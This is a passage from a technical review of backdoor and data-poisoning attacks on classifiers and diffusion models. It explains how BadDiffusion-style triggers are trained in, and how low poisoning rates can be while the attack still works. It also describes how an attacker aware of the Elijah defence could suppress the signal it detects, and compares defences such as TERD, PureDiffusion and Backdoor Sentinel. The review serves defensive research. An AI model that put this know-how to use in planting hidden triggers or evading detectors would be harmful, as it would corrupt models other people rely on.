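Pointing u exactly along the trigger is an idealisation. When Seddik and Seddik trained u together with the other parameters, its overlap with the trigger was 95% of the maximum at a strength of 4 and 64% at a strength of 16. When the overlap is partial, the component of the trigger along u produces the quartic growth, and the rest of the trigger acts through the linear weights.

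Their experiments support a difference between the two models more firmly than they support the exact exponents. On synthetic data with 1% poisoning, both models classified 93% of clean inputs correctly. At a trigger strength of 1, the attack succeeded on 8% of triggered inputs in both models. At a strength of 5, it succeeded on 70% with the quadratic feature and 33% without it. On MNIST, the gap in attack success was far larger, 97% against 15% at a strength of 1, but clean accuracy also differed, 97% against 85%. The theory predicts equal clean accuracy, so something besides the trigger must have separated the two models.

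The exponents for image datasets come from training points drawn from Gaussian clusters with the same means and covariances as the images. The close fit therefore shows that the formulas work for finite samples, but it is weaker evidence about real images. In a separate test on a neural network, the attack reached a given success rate with a weaker trigger when the network learned its features than when they were frozen, at every poison fraction. An auditor who assumed a linear model would therefore overestimate how strong a trigger has to be. This comparison measures the trigger strength at which an attack reaches a threshold, so it doesn't show how the response changes with trigger strength below or above that threshold.

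### The learned weight rises and then falls

When training and test strengths rise together, the response can keep growing while the model becomes less sensitive to the trigger. In the linear model, the weight along the trigger is the response divided by α, which makes it proportional to

πα / (πα² + 2).

This rises at first, peaks at α = √(2/π) and then falls.

Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, had already derived the same shape for linear regression on random inputs with no class structure. With little regularisation (a penalty on large weights), the weight along the trigger is proportional to θα/(1 + θα²), where θ is the poisoned share of the whole dataset. With two classes of equal size, θ = π/2, which makes the two expressions the same function of α.

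Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, extend this to data with two classes, noise of any covariance, and about as many input dimensions as training examples. They also separate the two strengths, varying α in training while holding the test trigger fixed. For the squared loss, and a trigger direction unrelated to the class difference, the learned weight along the trigger is

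Aα / (B + Cα²),

where A, B and C are positive constants that depend on the data, the regularisation and the poisoned share. For small α the weight is close to (A/B)α, so it grows in proportion to the training strength. It peaks at α = √(B/C), where it equals A/(2√(BC)), and for large α it shrinks like A/(Cα).

For example, suppose 5% of the data is poisoned, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and each class mean is at distance 1 from the midpoint. With plentiful data and almost no regularisation, the paper's formulas give A = 0.145, B = 2 and C = 0.0975, and the peak is at a training strength of about 4.5.

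| Training strength α | Response to a test trigger of strength 1 | Response to a test trigger of strength α |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.069 | 0.069 |
| 2 | 0.121 | 0.243 |
| 4 | 0.163 | 0.652 |
| 8 | 0.141 | 1.126 |
| 16 | 0.086 | 1.377 |
| 32 | 0.046 | 1.458 |

The middle column also gives the learned weight, because the test trigger there has strength 1. Both columns cover the same six models. Their response to a fixed test trigger peaks and then falls by almost three quarters, but their response to a matching trigger rises toward a ceiling of A/C, or about 1.49.

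The weight falls because a distant cluster takes a smaller weight to fit. If the poisoned inputs lie 32 units along the trigger's direction, a small weight brings their output to the label, and a larger one would overshoot.

Logistic regression doesn't penalise overshooting, yet its weight also peaks and falls toward zero. Once the poisoned examples are far on the correct side of the boundary, they contribute almost nothing to the gradient, while regularisation continues to shrink the weight. Flynn and colleagues prove that for large α the weight is at most of order log(α)/α. If the test trigger has the same strength, the response is therefore at most of order log(α). It eventually grows much more slowly than the trigger, though it need not level off at a label value.

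### Experiments with a fixed test trigger

Flynn and colleagues tested these predictions on CIFAR-10 photographs of airplanes and automobiles. They poisoned 5% of the training set with a 2-by-2-pixel patch, using 20 training strengths between 0 and 1.5, and always tested at strength 0.5. Strength is the length of the shift, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. They averaged the results over 25 runs.

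In logistic regression, the attack success rate rose to a peak and then declined as the training trigger got stronger, while accuracy on clean images increased. Gaussian data with the same means and covariance gave closely matching curves, as did the theory. A ResNet-18 showed the same trends in attack success and clean accuracy, although the proofs cover only linear classifiers.

Clean accuracy rises because strongly shifted examples interfere less with learning the real classes. In the example with A = 0.145, the average output for a clean input of the target class rises from 0.45 at a training strength of 0 to 0.49 at 32. In the theory, the larger output improves accuracy only because the training set is finite. Random error in the learned weights adds noise to the output, and a larger class signal is easier to distinguish from that noise. Flynn and colleagues estimate that this noise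 accounts for about 20% of the output's variance in their CIFAR-10 setting.

Retraining therefore changes the output for clean inputs as well as the response to the trigger, and both affect the success rate. For a linear classifier, the success rate is

Φ((α_test × weight along the trigger − clean signal) / σ),

where Φ is the normal probability used earlier, σ is the standard deviation of the output, and the clean signal is the average output for a clean input of the target class. The clean signal is still rising when the weight peaks, so the numerator has already begun to fall.

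The ResNet-18 results don't show how far the linear regime of any single network extends. A patch of strength 0.5 changes these small images by a root-mean-square average of about 2.3 gray levels. That is well above the typical departure scales of the image encoders described earlier, though those networks and directions were different. Flynn and colleagues repeated the experiment with other test strengths, but they recorded success rates, which don't show whether a network's output moved in proportion to the patch.

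### Changing the strength on a fixed model

A linear classifier's response is exactly proportional to the strength of the test trigger, regardless of what happened in training. The quadratic model's average response to a test trigger of strength s is a multiple of s plus a multiple of s², and the response has no upper limit. The table compares the two ways of doubling the trigger when 1% of one class is poisoned.

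| Model | Trained at 4, tested at 4 | Trained at 4, tested at 8 | Trained at 8, tested at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.124 | 0.248 | 0.407 |
| With the quadratic feature | 0.644 | 2.421 | 1.461 |

Doubling the trigger doubles the response of the fixed linear model, but more than triples it when the model is retrained with the stronger trigger. For the quadratic model, doubling the trigger multiplies the response by 3.8 when the model is fixed but by only 2.3 when it is retrained, because training adjusts the weights to keep the stronger trigger from overshooting the label. A curve from retrained models can therefore bend upward even when each model is linear, or level off even when each model's response is accelerating.

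The first-order expansion greatly underestimates the fixed quadratic model's response to the trigger. At an average clean input, the model's Jacobian predicts a response of 0.077 at trigger strength 4, which is 12% of the actual 0.644. The rest of the response comes from the squared term, whose slope is zero at that input. Saturation cannot explain the gap, because the quadratic function has no flat region.

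Success rates can also make a fixed model's response look disproportionate when it is proportional, so testing proportionality requires measuring the change in the output itself. In the example with 5% poisoning, raising the test strength from 4 to 8 doubles the response of the linear classifier trained at a strength of 4, from 0.65 to 1.30, but the success rate rises only from 65% to 95%. At 16 the response doubles again, but the success rate can rise by only another five points. With no trigger, the success rate is 17%, because noise alone puts that share of inputs on the wrong side of the decision boundary.

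### A linear gain minus a quadratic penalty

For a fixed model that isn't linear, a common approach is to subtract a worst-case curvature term from the linear prediction. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *IAG*, do this for vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. They define the margin as the log-probability of the target output minus the log of the total probability of all other outputs, so a positive margin means that the target is more likely than everything else together. For a shift of size ε, they bound the new margin from below, with high probability, by

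original margin + mγε − Cε².

Here m is the minimum distance the shift moves the model's internal representation per unit of ε. The alignment γ is a lower bound on the cosine between that movement and the direction in which the margin rises fastest. The constant C limits the second-order error, much as half the Hessian norm does in the remainder bound for smooth functions.

The guaranteed gain, mγε − Cε², peaks at ε = mγ/(2C). With mγ = 2 and C = 0.5, it is 1.5 at a shift of 1, peaks at 2 at a shift of 2, and returns to zero at a shift of 4. At the peak, the penalty Cε² is half the linear gain mγε, so the linear prediction may be far from accurate. The penalty is at most 10% of the linear gain for shifts up to a fifth of the shift at the peak, or 0.4 in this example.

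The response can keep rising even where the lower bound falls, so the bound doesn't establish Li and colleagues' inference that success improves for small shifts and then saturates as second-order effects take over. In the example, a margin that grows by exactly 2ε satisfies the bound at every shift size, and so does one that grows by 2ε + 0.5ε². Beyond ε = 2, the bound merely stops guaranteeing a larger gain. The bound also assumes local linearity, which the analysis doesn't test, so it can't be evidence that the model is linear over that range.

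The peak in this bound and the similar peak in the learned weight describe different experiments. In the bound, m, γ and C are constants of one trained model, and ε is the size of the shift applied to it. In the theory by Flynn and colleagues, each point on the curve represents a newly trained model tested with the same trigger. Retraining the vision-language model at another trigger strength could change all three constants and so move the peak in the bound.

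## Proportional trigger shifts in backdoored diffusion models

Some backdoor defences for image generators assume that adding the trigger shifts a network's output by a fixed multiple of the trigger. This multiple, λ, is called the trigger-shift scale. The assumption resembles the first-order expansion, where the multiple is the network's slope at a clean input. In backdoored models, however, the training loss determines λ, which can differ from that slope by a factor of two.

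### How a diffusion model works and how a backdoor changes it

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each of many steps. Its network learns to predict the noise. In training, the network sees mixtures of an image x₀ and noise ε, whose values come from a standard normal distribution:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) ε.

The timestep t runs from 1 to 1,000. A fixed schedule sets αₜ, a number slightly below 1, for each timestep, and ᾱₜ is the product of α₁ through αₜ. In the standard schedule, 1 − αₜ rises linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02. By the last timestep, ᾱₜ is about 0.00004, so the mixture is almost pure noise. The network receives xₜ and t and learns to output ε.

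Generation starts at timestep 1,000 and works back to 1. At each step, the standard sampler computes

xₜ₋₁ = [xₜ − (1 − αₜ)/√(1 − ᾱₜ) × network output] / √αₜ + a little fresh noise.

Chou, Chen and Ho (2022), in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, describe an attack called BadDiffusion. Its aim is that noise with a trigger δ added to it should turn into a chosen target image, while ordinary noise still turns into ordinary images. In the poisoned training examples, x₀ is the target and the mixture includes the trigger:

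xₜ = √ᾱₜ x₀ + (1 − √ᾱₜ) δ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) ε.

The trigger therefore grows stronger as the target fades. The network still learns to output ε on clean examples, but it learns to output ε + λₜδ on poisoned ones. The extra term makes the standard sampler gradually remove the trigger while it builds up the target. Poisoning 5% of the data was enough for the attack to work.

In the original attack, the shift used in training is a clean image with the trigger pasted onto it. Later analyses simplify this shift to the trigger alone, which an attacker adds to the noise when generating an image.

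### Elijah's one-step test

An, Chou and colleagues (2023), in *Elijah*, built the first defence that both detects and removes such backdoors. They assume that the trigger moves the mean of the network's output by λ times the trigger. To find an unknown trigger, they search for a pattern τ that minimises

‖average over ε of [network output for ε + τ at the last timestep] − λτ‖,

with λ = 0.5. Averaging removes the noise from the output, since its mean is zero. The search uses only the last timestep, where denoising begins, because the defender knows the input distribution there without running the sampler.

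Elijah then generates 16 images from noise with the recovered pattern added. If the images are almost identical, the model probably has a backdoor. To detect backdoors, a classifier uses a measure of how noisy the images look and the average difference between them.

An and colleagues tested 151 clean and 296 backdoored models, covering three attacks and three types of diffusion model. Detection accuracy was between 98% and 100% for every combination of attack and model type, even though the classifier had trained on models with a different attack.

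A pattern of all zeros minimises the loss, because the average output for ordinary noise is zero. In a backdoored model, the real trigger also minimises the loss, but the search can still end at zero or at some other pattern. The output may therefore still move in proportion to the trigger even when the search fails to find it.

### Deriving the scale

An and colleagues found λ = 0.5 by trying values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and keeping the one that gave the best detection. Truong and Le (2025), in *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*, derive the scale from the attack's equations as part of a defence called PureDiffusion. For BadDiffusion, a single step of the poisoned process is

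xₜ = √αₜ xₜ₋₁ + (1 − √αₜ) δ + noise.

Solving for xₜ₋₁ shows that reversing the step requires subtracting (1 − √αₜ)δ/√αₜ. The sampler subtracts the network's output times (1 − αₜ)/(√αₜ√(1 − ᾱₜ)). If the output contains λₜδ, the two amounts match when

λₜ = (1 − √αₜ)√(1 − ᾱₜ)/(1 − αₜ) = √(1 − ᾱₜ)/(1 + √αₜ).

The shorter form follows because 1 − αₜ equals (1 − √αₜ)(1 + √αₜ). The table lists the scale for the standard schedule in the order the sampler reaches the timesteps.

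| Timestep | Multiple of the trigger in the input, 1 − √ᾱₜ | Multiple in the output, λₜ | Output multiple divided by input multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.994 | 0.503 | 0.51 |
| 500 | 0.720 | 0.481 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.053 | 0.161 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 0.00005 | 0.005 | 100 |

The value at timestep 1,000 explains why 0.5 worked best for Elijah. *TERD* (Mo, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes 0.5 as a compromise between a scale of 1 for BadDiffusion and 0 for another attack. But its own formula for BadDiffusion is the same as the one above, so 0.5 is close to the exact value for that attack.

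The last column shows that λₜ is not a fixed ratio between the output's shift and the input's. As denoising proceeds, the trigger in the input shrinks much faster than λₜ does. At timestep 1, the network must output 100 times the small amount of trigger that remains.

Elijah's general formulation uses the same sequence of trigger multiples for the input and the output. This does not fit BadDiffusion, where one step after denoising begins, the input still contains about 99% of the trigger but the output contains only half of it. The one-step loss avoids this problem because it needs only the output's multiple at the last timestep.

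### Estimating the scale from outputs

A defender who cannot see the schedule can estimate λₜ by experiment. Truong and Le plant a backdoor with a trigger of their own, δ̂, in a copy of the suspect model, run it, and compute

λₜ = (network output · δ̂)/‖δ̂‖².

This is the multiple of δ̂ closest to the output. It should also apply to the unknown trigger, because the formula for λₜ depends only on the schedule. In *PureDiffusion*, an earlier version of the work, Truong and Le (2024) measured the scales for several trigger-target pairs and found only slight differences.

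The projection returns a number even when the output is not proportional to the trigger. If the output is (3, 4) and the trigger is (1, 0), the estimate is 3, although the larger part of the output points in another direction. Checking for proportionality also requires examining what remains after subtracting λₜδ̂ and averaging over the noise. The estimate also requires the defender to plant the surrogate backdoor with the same kind of attack, since other attacks train the network to a different scale.

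### Where the proportionality comes from

The trigger is a very large input shift. For example, a patch of 14 by 14 pixels that adds 1 to every colour value it covers, on these models' scale from −1 to 1, changes 588 values. The shift therefore has length √588, or about 24.2, whereas the noise along the same direction has a standard deviation of 1. On a 32 by 32 image, this is a root-mean-square change of about 56 gray levels. The image encoders described earlier, which are a different kind of network, typically had departure scales below one gray level.

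Taylor's theorem doesn't establish how accurate the linear prediction is for a shift of this size. But we can calculate the prediction for a perfectly trained network at the last timestep and compare it with the response. A clean input at that timestep is almost pure noise, and the correct output is the same noise, so the network returns its input unchanged. Its Jacobian is therefore the identity matrix, and the linear prediction for the trigger is δ. However, the loss on poisoned examples trains the network to respond with 0.503δ, about half as much.

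The table follows such a network along the direction of the 14 by 14 patch.

| Position of the input along the patch's direction | Where such inputs occur | Output along that direction | Linear prediction from clean noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Average clean noise | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Clean noise, one standard deviation up | 1 | 1 |
| 12.1 | Trigger at half strength | Not set by training | 12.1 |
| 24.2 | Trigger at full strength | 12.2 | 24.2 |
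| 25.2 | Full strength, one standard deviation up | 13.2 | 25.2 |

The slope is 1 around both clean and triggered noise, but it must fall below 1 somewhere between them. The scale of 0.503 is the slope of a straight line from the clean cluster to the triggered one, and the network need not follow that line. A trigger at half strength could move the output half as far as the full trigger does, just as far, or not at all, because the training data contains no such inputs at this timestep.

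The proportionality therefore holds across separately trained models. If an attacker trains one model with δ and another with 2δ, the second model's mean output moves twice as far in response to its own trigger. Doubling the trigger strength on a single trained model is not guaranteed to double the shift in its mean output.

Two experiments by An and colleagues support the view that training creates the shift. In the first, they acted as attackers who knew about Elijah and added a term to the training loss that suppressed the output's shift at the last timestep. The backdoor failed to form. In the second, they trained the last timestep on clean data only and kept the shift at all the others, and the backdoor again failed to form.

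They also tried to remove backdoors by training the network to give the same output with and without the recovered pattern, which amounts to setting λ to zero for that pattern. Within 20 updates the original trigger stopped working. But a new search found a different pattern that still produced the target image, so the retraining had left the response to that pattern largely intact. Adding the model's ordinary training loss solved this, and the full method reduced the attack's success rate by an average of 99%.

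The second pattern also shows that a backdoored network can respond to shifts the attacker never used. The loss specifies the response only to the trigger, so the response to other patterns depends on how the network generalises.

### Attacks with other scales

The value of 0.5 depends on the attack. *TrojDiff* (Chen, Song and Li, 2023) trains the network to output only the noise on triggered inputs, with no trigger term, so the scale is zero and the network's mean output does not shift. The backdoor still works because the attacker uses a modified sampler that subtracts the trigger during generation.

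Truong and Le nevertheless derive a nonzero scale for TrojDiff, equal to about half the input shift at the last timestep. They get it by assuming that the network's output removes the trigger, as in BadDiffusion, but this assumption contradicts TrojDiff's training loss.

A search with λ = 0.5 might still find a weakened version of the trigger in a TrojDiff model. Near clean noise, the output shifts by about as much as the input, but at the full trigger it does not shift. If the output changes continuously, its shift must equal half the input's shift at some intermediate trigger strength. A trigger of that strength could satisfy Elijah's condition along the trigger's direction, which may help explain how An and colleagues detected TrojDiff with 98% accuracy.

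The scale also depends on the sampler. *VillanDiffusion* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2023) shows that a backdoor for a deterministic sampler, which adds no fresh noise between steps, needs a trigger term twice as large. BadDiffusion fails on such samplers because its term is too small. On the standard schedule, doubling the scale gives about 1.005 at the last timestep. The response to the trigger then almost equals the linear prediction of δ, even though the shift is just as large.

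This agreement would make detection harder. A clean network that kept returning its input unchanged, even far from ordinary noise, would respond to the trigger in nearly the same way as the backdoored one, so the first denoising step would give almost no evidence of the backdoor. An and colleagues reported 100% detection accuracy for VillanDiffusion backdoors with 11 deterministic samplers, so real networks probably differ from this ideal.

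### Cancelling the scale

Mo and colleagues designed TERD to work without knowing λ. They add the same candidate trigger to two independent noise samples, ε₁ and ε₂, and minimise the length of

(output for ε₁ − ε₁) − (output for ε₂ − ε₂).

If each output is its noise plus the same multiple of the trigger, the difference is zero for any multiple. Any displacement shared by both noise samples cancels, so the method does not require proportionality. An additional term rewards longer triggers to keep the search from collapsing to a zero trigger.

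A clean network that returned its input unchanged would also pass this test for every candidate trigger, so the method must rely on how real clean networks behave on inputs far from their training data. Mo and colleagues report that the trigger recovered from a clean model is close to zero, and they use the trigger's size to decide whether a model has a backdoor.

On CIFAR-10, TERD classified all 100 clean and 120 backdoored models correctly. It also detected every backdoor when the attacker poisoned only 2% of the data, the lowest rate at which the attacks worked.

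TERD can also screen noise inputs by testing whether each one fits ordinary noise or triggered noise better. For the 14 by 14 patch, the two distributions lie 24.2 standard deviations apart, so a defender who knew the trigger exactly would almost never misclassify an input. At a tenth of the trigger strength, they would be only 2.4 apart, and about 11% of inputs would be misclassified. Mo and colleagues found that TERD performed worse when they scaled triggers down this far. But the attack then badly damaged the model's ordinary images, because the network could no longer separate the two kinds of input either.

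### Fitting the trigger over many steps

PureDiffusion searches for a trigger that produces the right shift at many timesteps. Its loss is the average of

‖network output − λₜδ‖²

over different noise samples and timesteps. To compute the output at a given timestep, Truong and Le start with the candidate trigger at timestep 1,000 and run the sampler down to that point. A second stage refines the result with a loss like TERD's, which requires two noise samples with the same trigger to produce consistent outputs.

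The exact formula for λₜ matters little here. To save computation, Truong and Le use only the first 50 denoising steps, and with the standard schedule λₜ falls only from 0.5025 to 0.5024 over those steps. A constant value of 0.5 would give almost the same loss. PureDiffusion's advantage over Elijah more likely comes from requiring the trigger to work through a sequence of steps, and from the refinement stage. Searches that covered more steps did recover more effective triggers.

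Truong and Le also tested each loss separately. The shift loss alone recovered patterns that produced the target image 92.75% of the time but lay an average distance of 29.8 from the true trigger. The consistency loss alone recovered closer patterns, at a distance of 19.3, but they produced the target image only 72.89% of the time. With both losses, the success rate was 93.12% and the distance was 18.3. Matching the expected shift therefore works well for finding a pattern that activates the backdoor, but many different patterns match that shift.

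### Where detection succeeds and fails

Truong and Le compared the three defences on 100 clean and 200 backdoored models. The default triggers were simple ones from the original attacks, such as a white or gray box and a small stop sign. The difficult triggers included warning signs and a larger stop sign.

| Attack | Defence | Accuracy, default triggers | Accuracy, difficult triggers | Backdoored models found, difficult triggers |
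|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | Elijah | 75.0% | 33.4% | 25.0% |
| BadDiffusion | TERD | 97.5% | 41.2% | 11.7% |
| BadDiffusion | PureDiffusion | 100% | 95.1% | 92.6% |
| TrojDiff | Elijah | 57.9% | 38.2% | 15.9% |
| TrojDiff | TERD | 95.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% |
| TrojDiff | PureDiffusion | 100% | 98.8% | 98.3% |
| VillanDiffusion | Elijah | 27.7% | 28.3% | 8.2% |
| VillanDiffusion | TERD | 91.3% | 32.6% | 5.8% |
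| VillanDiffusion | PureDiffusion | 100% | 82.7% | 76.2% |

Two thirds of the models had backdoors, so a detector that labeled every model clean would be right 33% of the time. On difficult triggers, Elijah and TERD were often only slightly more accurate than that, and sometimes less accurate.

The formula for the scale does not contain the trigger, so the scale is the same for simple and difficult triggers. The drop in accuracy is therefore better evidence that the search failed than that proportionality failed. In Truong and Le's 2025 tests with the large stop sign, on diffusion models of the kind described above, the patterns that Elijah and TERD recovered never produced the target image, while PureDiffusion's did so 69% of the time. The same trigger was easier to recover on score-based models, a related type of diffusion model, where Elijah's pattern worked 56% of the time, TERD's 46%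 and PureDiffusion's 99%.

Elijah's results here are far worse than those An and colleagues reported. Mo and colleagues also found it unreliable. In their tests it missed nearly half of the BadDiffusion models and labelled every TrojDiff model and every clean model in the comparison as backdoored. Both teams that reported worse results were comparing Elijah with a newer defence of their own. The triggers and the detectors' training data also differed between studies, so the rankings are less certain than the large gaps suggest.

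A low poisoning rate leaves the loss on each poisoned example unchanged, but the network trains on fewer of them and may learn the shift less accurately. Truong and Le varied the rate from 10% to 50%, using the small stop sign as the trigger. At around 10%, the patterns from Elijah and TERD rarely produced the target, while PureDiffusion's still succeeded relatively often. All three improved as the rate rose.

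An and colleagues had found that Elijah detected BadDiffusion at every rate they tried, down to 5%. The two results measure different things, since a detector can flag a model even if the recovered pattern only sometimes activates the backdoor. The choice of trigger may also matter.

PureDiffusion combines two detection rules because each alone misses many backdoored models. The first checks whether the recovered trigger makes the generated images much more alike, and it found only 52% of models whose backdoors had three different targets. The second checks whether the recovered trigger differs from ordinary noise, and it found only 24% of models whose triggers the attacker had kept close to noise. Flagging a model when either rule applied raised both detection rates to at least 97%.

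### Looking for jumps between steps

Recovering a trigger is difficult, and in text-to-image models the trigger may be a word in the prompt, with no pattern to add to the noise. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, avoid the search. They list TERD and PureDiffusion, along with a defence called Diff-Cleanse, among the methods that depend on reconstructing the trigger. Their own detector, published in February 2026, compares the network's noise predictions at neighbouring timesteps:

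mean squared difference between the output at t and the output at t − 1.

This difference stays stable for clean prompts, but triggers tend to make it spike. The detector estimates the mean and standard deviation of the difference at each timestep from 500 clean prompts. It flags a prompt if any difference in the monitored range exceeds the mean by a set number of standard deviations, which ranges from 2.5 to 6 depending on the timestep. The limit is stricter at timesteps where clean prompts vary more. An auditor needs only a log of the noise predictions, not the model's weights.

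The method doesn't use a trigger-shift scale, and a proportional shift would not by itself cause the spikes. In BadDiffusion, λₜ changes smoothly between timesteps, so the trigger's contribution is almost the same in neighbouring outputs. Wang and colleagues attribute the spikes to the backdoor forcing the image from its normal course towards the attacker's target.

The detector averaged 86.1% accuracy across five text-triggered attacks on Stable Diffusion v1.4, compared with 75.1% for the next best method, which looks for changes in neuron activations early in generation. Accuracy was highest, at 96.2%, for a VillanDiffusion backdoor that produces nearly the same conspicuous image every time. It fell to 74.4% for an attack that edits the model's weights directly so that one object replaces another, and to 74.9% for one that plants the backdoor through a personalisation method. In the personalisation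 attack, the spikes appeared mainly in the middle and later steps of generation, so a test confined to the first denoising step would probably miss them.

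## How the range of validity is stated and tested

An and colleagues assumed that a trigger moves a diffusion model's output by 0.5 times the trigger. Because they gave a number, other researchers could check it and work out which attacks it fits. Papers that expand a network around an input rarely give readers as much to check. Szymkowiak and colleagues note that researchers often choose the shift size that performs best and then assume it is small enough, usually without testing that assumption.

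A testable claim of proportionality specifies the inputs, the directions of the shifts, the output quantity, the norm used to measure a shift, the largest shift covered, the tolerated deviation from proportionality, and the share of inputs that must stay within that tolerance. Published claims vary greatly in how many of these they specify.

### "Small enough", with no number

*AEVA*, a method that detects backdoors from a classifier's predicted labels alone, uses the expansion to argue that a trigger covering the whole image is impractical. Such a trigger must be faint to stay hidden. By the expansion, a faint trigger can change the label only if the gradient is very large, and a network with such gradients would also react to ordinary noise.

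The argument doesn't specify how small a trigger must be to count as faint. Any differentiable function follows its linear prediction for small enough shifts, so no experiment could contradict the claim as worded. But the argument works only if the linear prediction also holds for a trigger strong enough to change the label. Suppose there are two classes, and the trigger steadily moves the target's logit from 5 below the other class's to 5 above it. The target's probability rises by 0.987, while the linear prediction from the clean image is a rise of 0.066. The gradient can be tiny at the clean image even though it must be large somewhere between the clean and triggered images.

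The paper's main derivation uses a safer inequality,

|f(x + h) − f(x)| ≤ M‖h‖₁,

where ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes to the inputs. This holds for shifts of any size, provided that no partial derivative exceeds M in absolute value along the path. It limits the response without implying that the response is proportional.

### Linear inside a ball of radius ε

An attribution attack alters an image slightly so that the predicted class stays the same but the attribution map changes. Wang and Kong (2023), in *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations*, limit how far such an attack can move the map g(x). They assume that g is linear for every shift of length at most ε, which gives

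‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ ξε,

where ξ is the largest factor by which the Jacobian of g at x stretches any shift. In their main tests of this bound, ε was 0.05 or 0.1, depending on the dataset.

The assumption is that the map, not the logits, changes linearly with the input. The simplest map is the gradient of a logit. If the logit were linear, its gradient would be constant and no attack could change the map. For the gradient to change linearly, the logit must be quadratic. Since ReLU networks can have second derivatives of zero, Wang and Kong replace ReLU with softplus, so their bound applies to a smoothed version of the network.

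On CIFAR-10, they found remainders with a length of 0.07 to 0.09 and called them negligible compared with the average length of a map, 3.47. The relevant comparison is with the change in the map, which was also small. When an attacker could alter each pixel value by up to 0.1, the average change was between 0.20 and 0.41, depending on how they had trained the network. If the remainders came from similar shifts, they amounted to between 17% and 45% of the change. (The printed formula for the remainder also has a sign error. Taken literally, it would give twice the predicted change for a perfectly linear map.)

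Wang and Kong also found that between 0% and 6.2% of the attacked maps exceeded the bound, and they take this low rate as support for linearity. Although a map outside the bound disproves linearity for that image, the bound is too loose for a map inside it to prove much. On CIFAR-10, the average change was only 9% to 32% of the bound, so a map could often have changed twice as much as predicted and stayed inside.

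A factor c multiplies the bound to cover attacked maps that fall outside it. To set c, the image is shifted by ε in the direction with the largest predicted change, and c is raised above 1 if the map moves farther than predicted. This raised the average bound by at most 24% in the main tests, and no attacked map then fell outside it. However, the theorem behind the correction limits the remainder for every shift, which measuring one direction cannot confirm.

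### An appeal to earlier evidence

Pal and Vidal model a game between an attacker and a defender, using a linear approximation within 2ε of each input. To support this approximation, they cite "ample empirical evidence" from other work and reproduce plots of a CIFAR-10 network's decision boundary near many images. Each plot shows a plane through the image, spanned by the gradient direction and a random direction, and the boundary looks roughly straight. They conclude that the assumption partially holds for modern classifiers.

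For their game, the boundary must be straight and the linear approximation must put it at the right distance. A perfectly flat boundary could still be twice as far away as the gradient at x implies. The plots also come from a different network from those used in their experiments.

Their own results provide a more direct test. For a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, they report the accuracy of the real classifier and of its linear approximation. The one-step attack follows the gradient at the image, and the repeated attack recomputes the gradient at each of ten steps.

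| Attack | Defence | Accuracy, real classifier | Accuracy, linear approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | None | 63.0% | 48.3% |
| One step | Smoothing | 95.6% | 94.5% |
| Repeated | None | 47.7% | 85.6% |
| Repeated | Smoothing | 75.1% | 99.1% |

Pal and Vidal prove that, under the linear approximation, the one-step attack is the best response to any defence in their game. On the real classifier, however, the repeated attack does more damage. They explain that the repeated attack follows the real network's gradients and so does badly on the linear model. Recomputing the gradient can help an attacker only if the gradient changes within the allowed distance, and in the linear model it is constant.

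### A Lipschitz assumption beside a Taylor step

*From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, from May 2026, adds noise δ to a language model's input embedding and measures how much the loss gradient changes in the model's last block. A large change suggests a confident error. The derivation writes the change in the hidden state h that enters the last block as

Δh ≈ J(x)δ

and also assumes that ‖Δh‖ ≤ K‖δ‖ for some constant K. It requires the noise to be "small" but gives no size. The Lipschitz constant K cannot supply one.

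The derivation doesn't actually need this expansion. Its next step constructs a change to a weight matrix W that has the same effect as Δh on the next weighted sum:

ΔW = WΔh hᵀ/‖h‖².

Multiplying ΔW by h gives exactly WΔh, however large Δh is, and the Lipschitz bound then limits the size of ΔW. The shift has to be small only for the later assumption that the loss gradient changes in proportion to ΔW.

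The experiments vary the noise from 0.001 to 1 but measure only how well the method detects errors. The paper describes performance as stable to within 2%, although its AUC for Llama-2 on SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset, ranges from 0.69 to 0.80. Even perfectly stable detection would not show that Δh grows in proportion to the noise. Testing that requires comparing Δh with J(x)δ at each noise level.

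### An explicit remainder

Zhang and Wang write out the error of attribution patching, the linear estimate of what happens when a researcher replaces one internal activation:

error = δᵀHδ/2 + rest, with |rest| ≤ L‖δ‖³/6.

H is the Hessian of the output score at the starting activation, and L is an upper bound on how quickly H changes along the path. Suppose the linear estimate is 2, δᵀHδ is 0.4 and L‖δ‖³ is 0.12. The second-order term is half of δᵀHδ, or 0.2, and the remaining error is at most a sixth of L‖δ‖³, or 0.02, in either direction. The total error is therefore between 9% and 11% of the linear estimate.

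L is hard to find, so Zhang and Wang estimated it from the Hessian at three points along each path. With these estimates, the bound held for 82% of component-prompt pairs in GPT-2 and 95% in the language model Gemma-2-2B. Since the bound always holds for a correct L, the estimates were presumably too low in the other cases. A bound that uses an estimated L therefore needs a reported failure rate.

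This formula assumes a smooth network. *Finite-Horizon Input-Output Dynamics of Minibatch Perturbations in AdamW* (2026) gives the additional term needed for a network with ReLU units.

That paper studies how a small change to one batch of training data affects later training steps. It splits the error of each step's linear prediction into a smooth Taylor remainder and a part that appears only when the change moves the network into another activation region. The same split works for input shifts. In that case, the logits of a plain ReLU network have only the second part.

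### A measured tolerance

To measure the departure scale, Szymkowiak and colleagues fix the output, the directions, the norm and the tolerance in advance, then find the size of the input shift for each image by experiment. Half of the images have a shorter linear regime than the median departure scale. The median also does not show differences between directions. For CLIP, in a typical image at the departure scale, the upper quartile of the size ratio across single directions was 1.4 times the lower quartile.

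The table compares what the examples specify.

| Wording | Output | Shifts | Largest size | Tolerance | Reported test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Small enough" | Class probability | Faint trigger | None given | None given | None of proportionality |
| Ball of radius ε | Attribution map | Every direction | Length 0.05 or 0.1 | Remainder "negligible" | Up to 6.2% of maps outside the bound |
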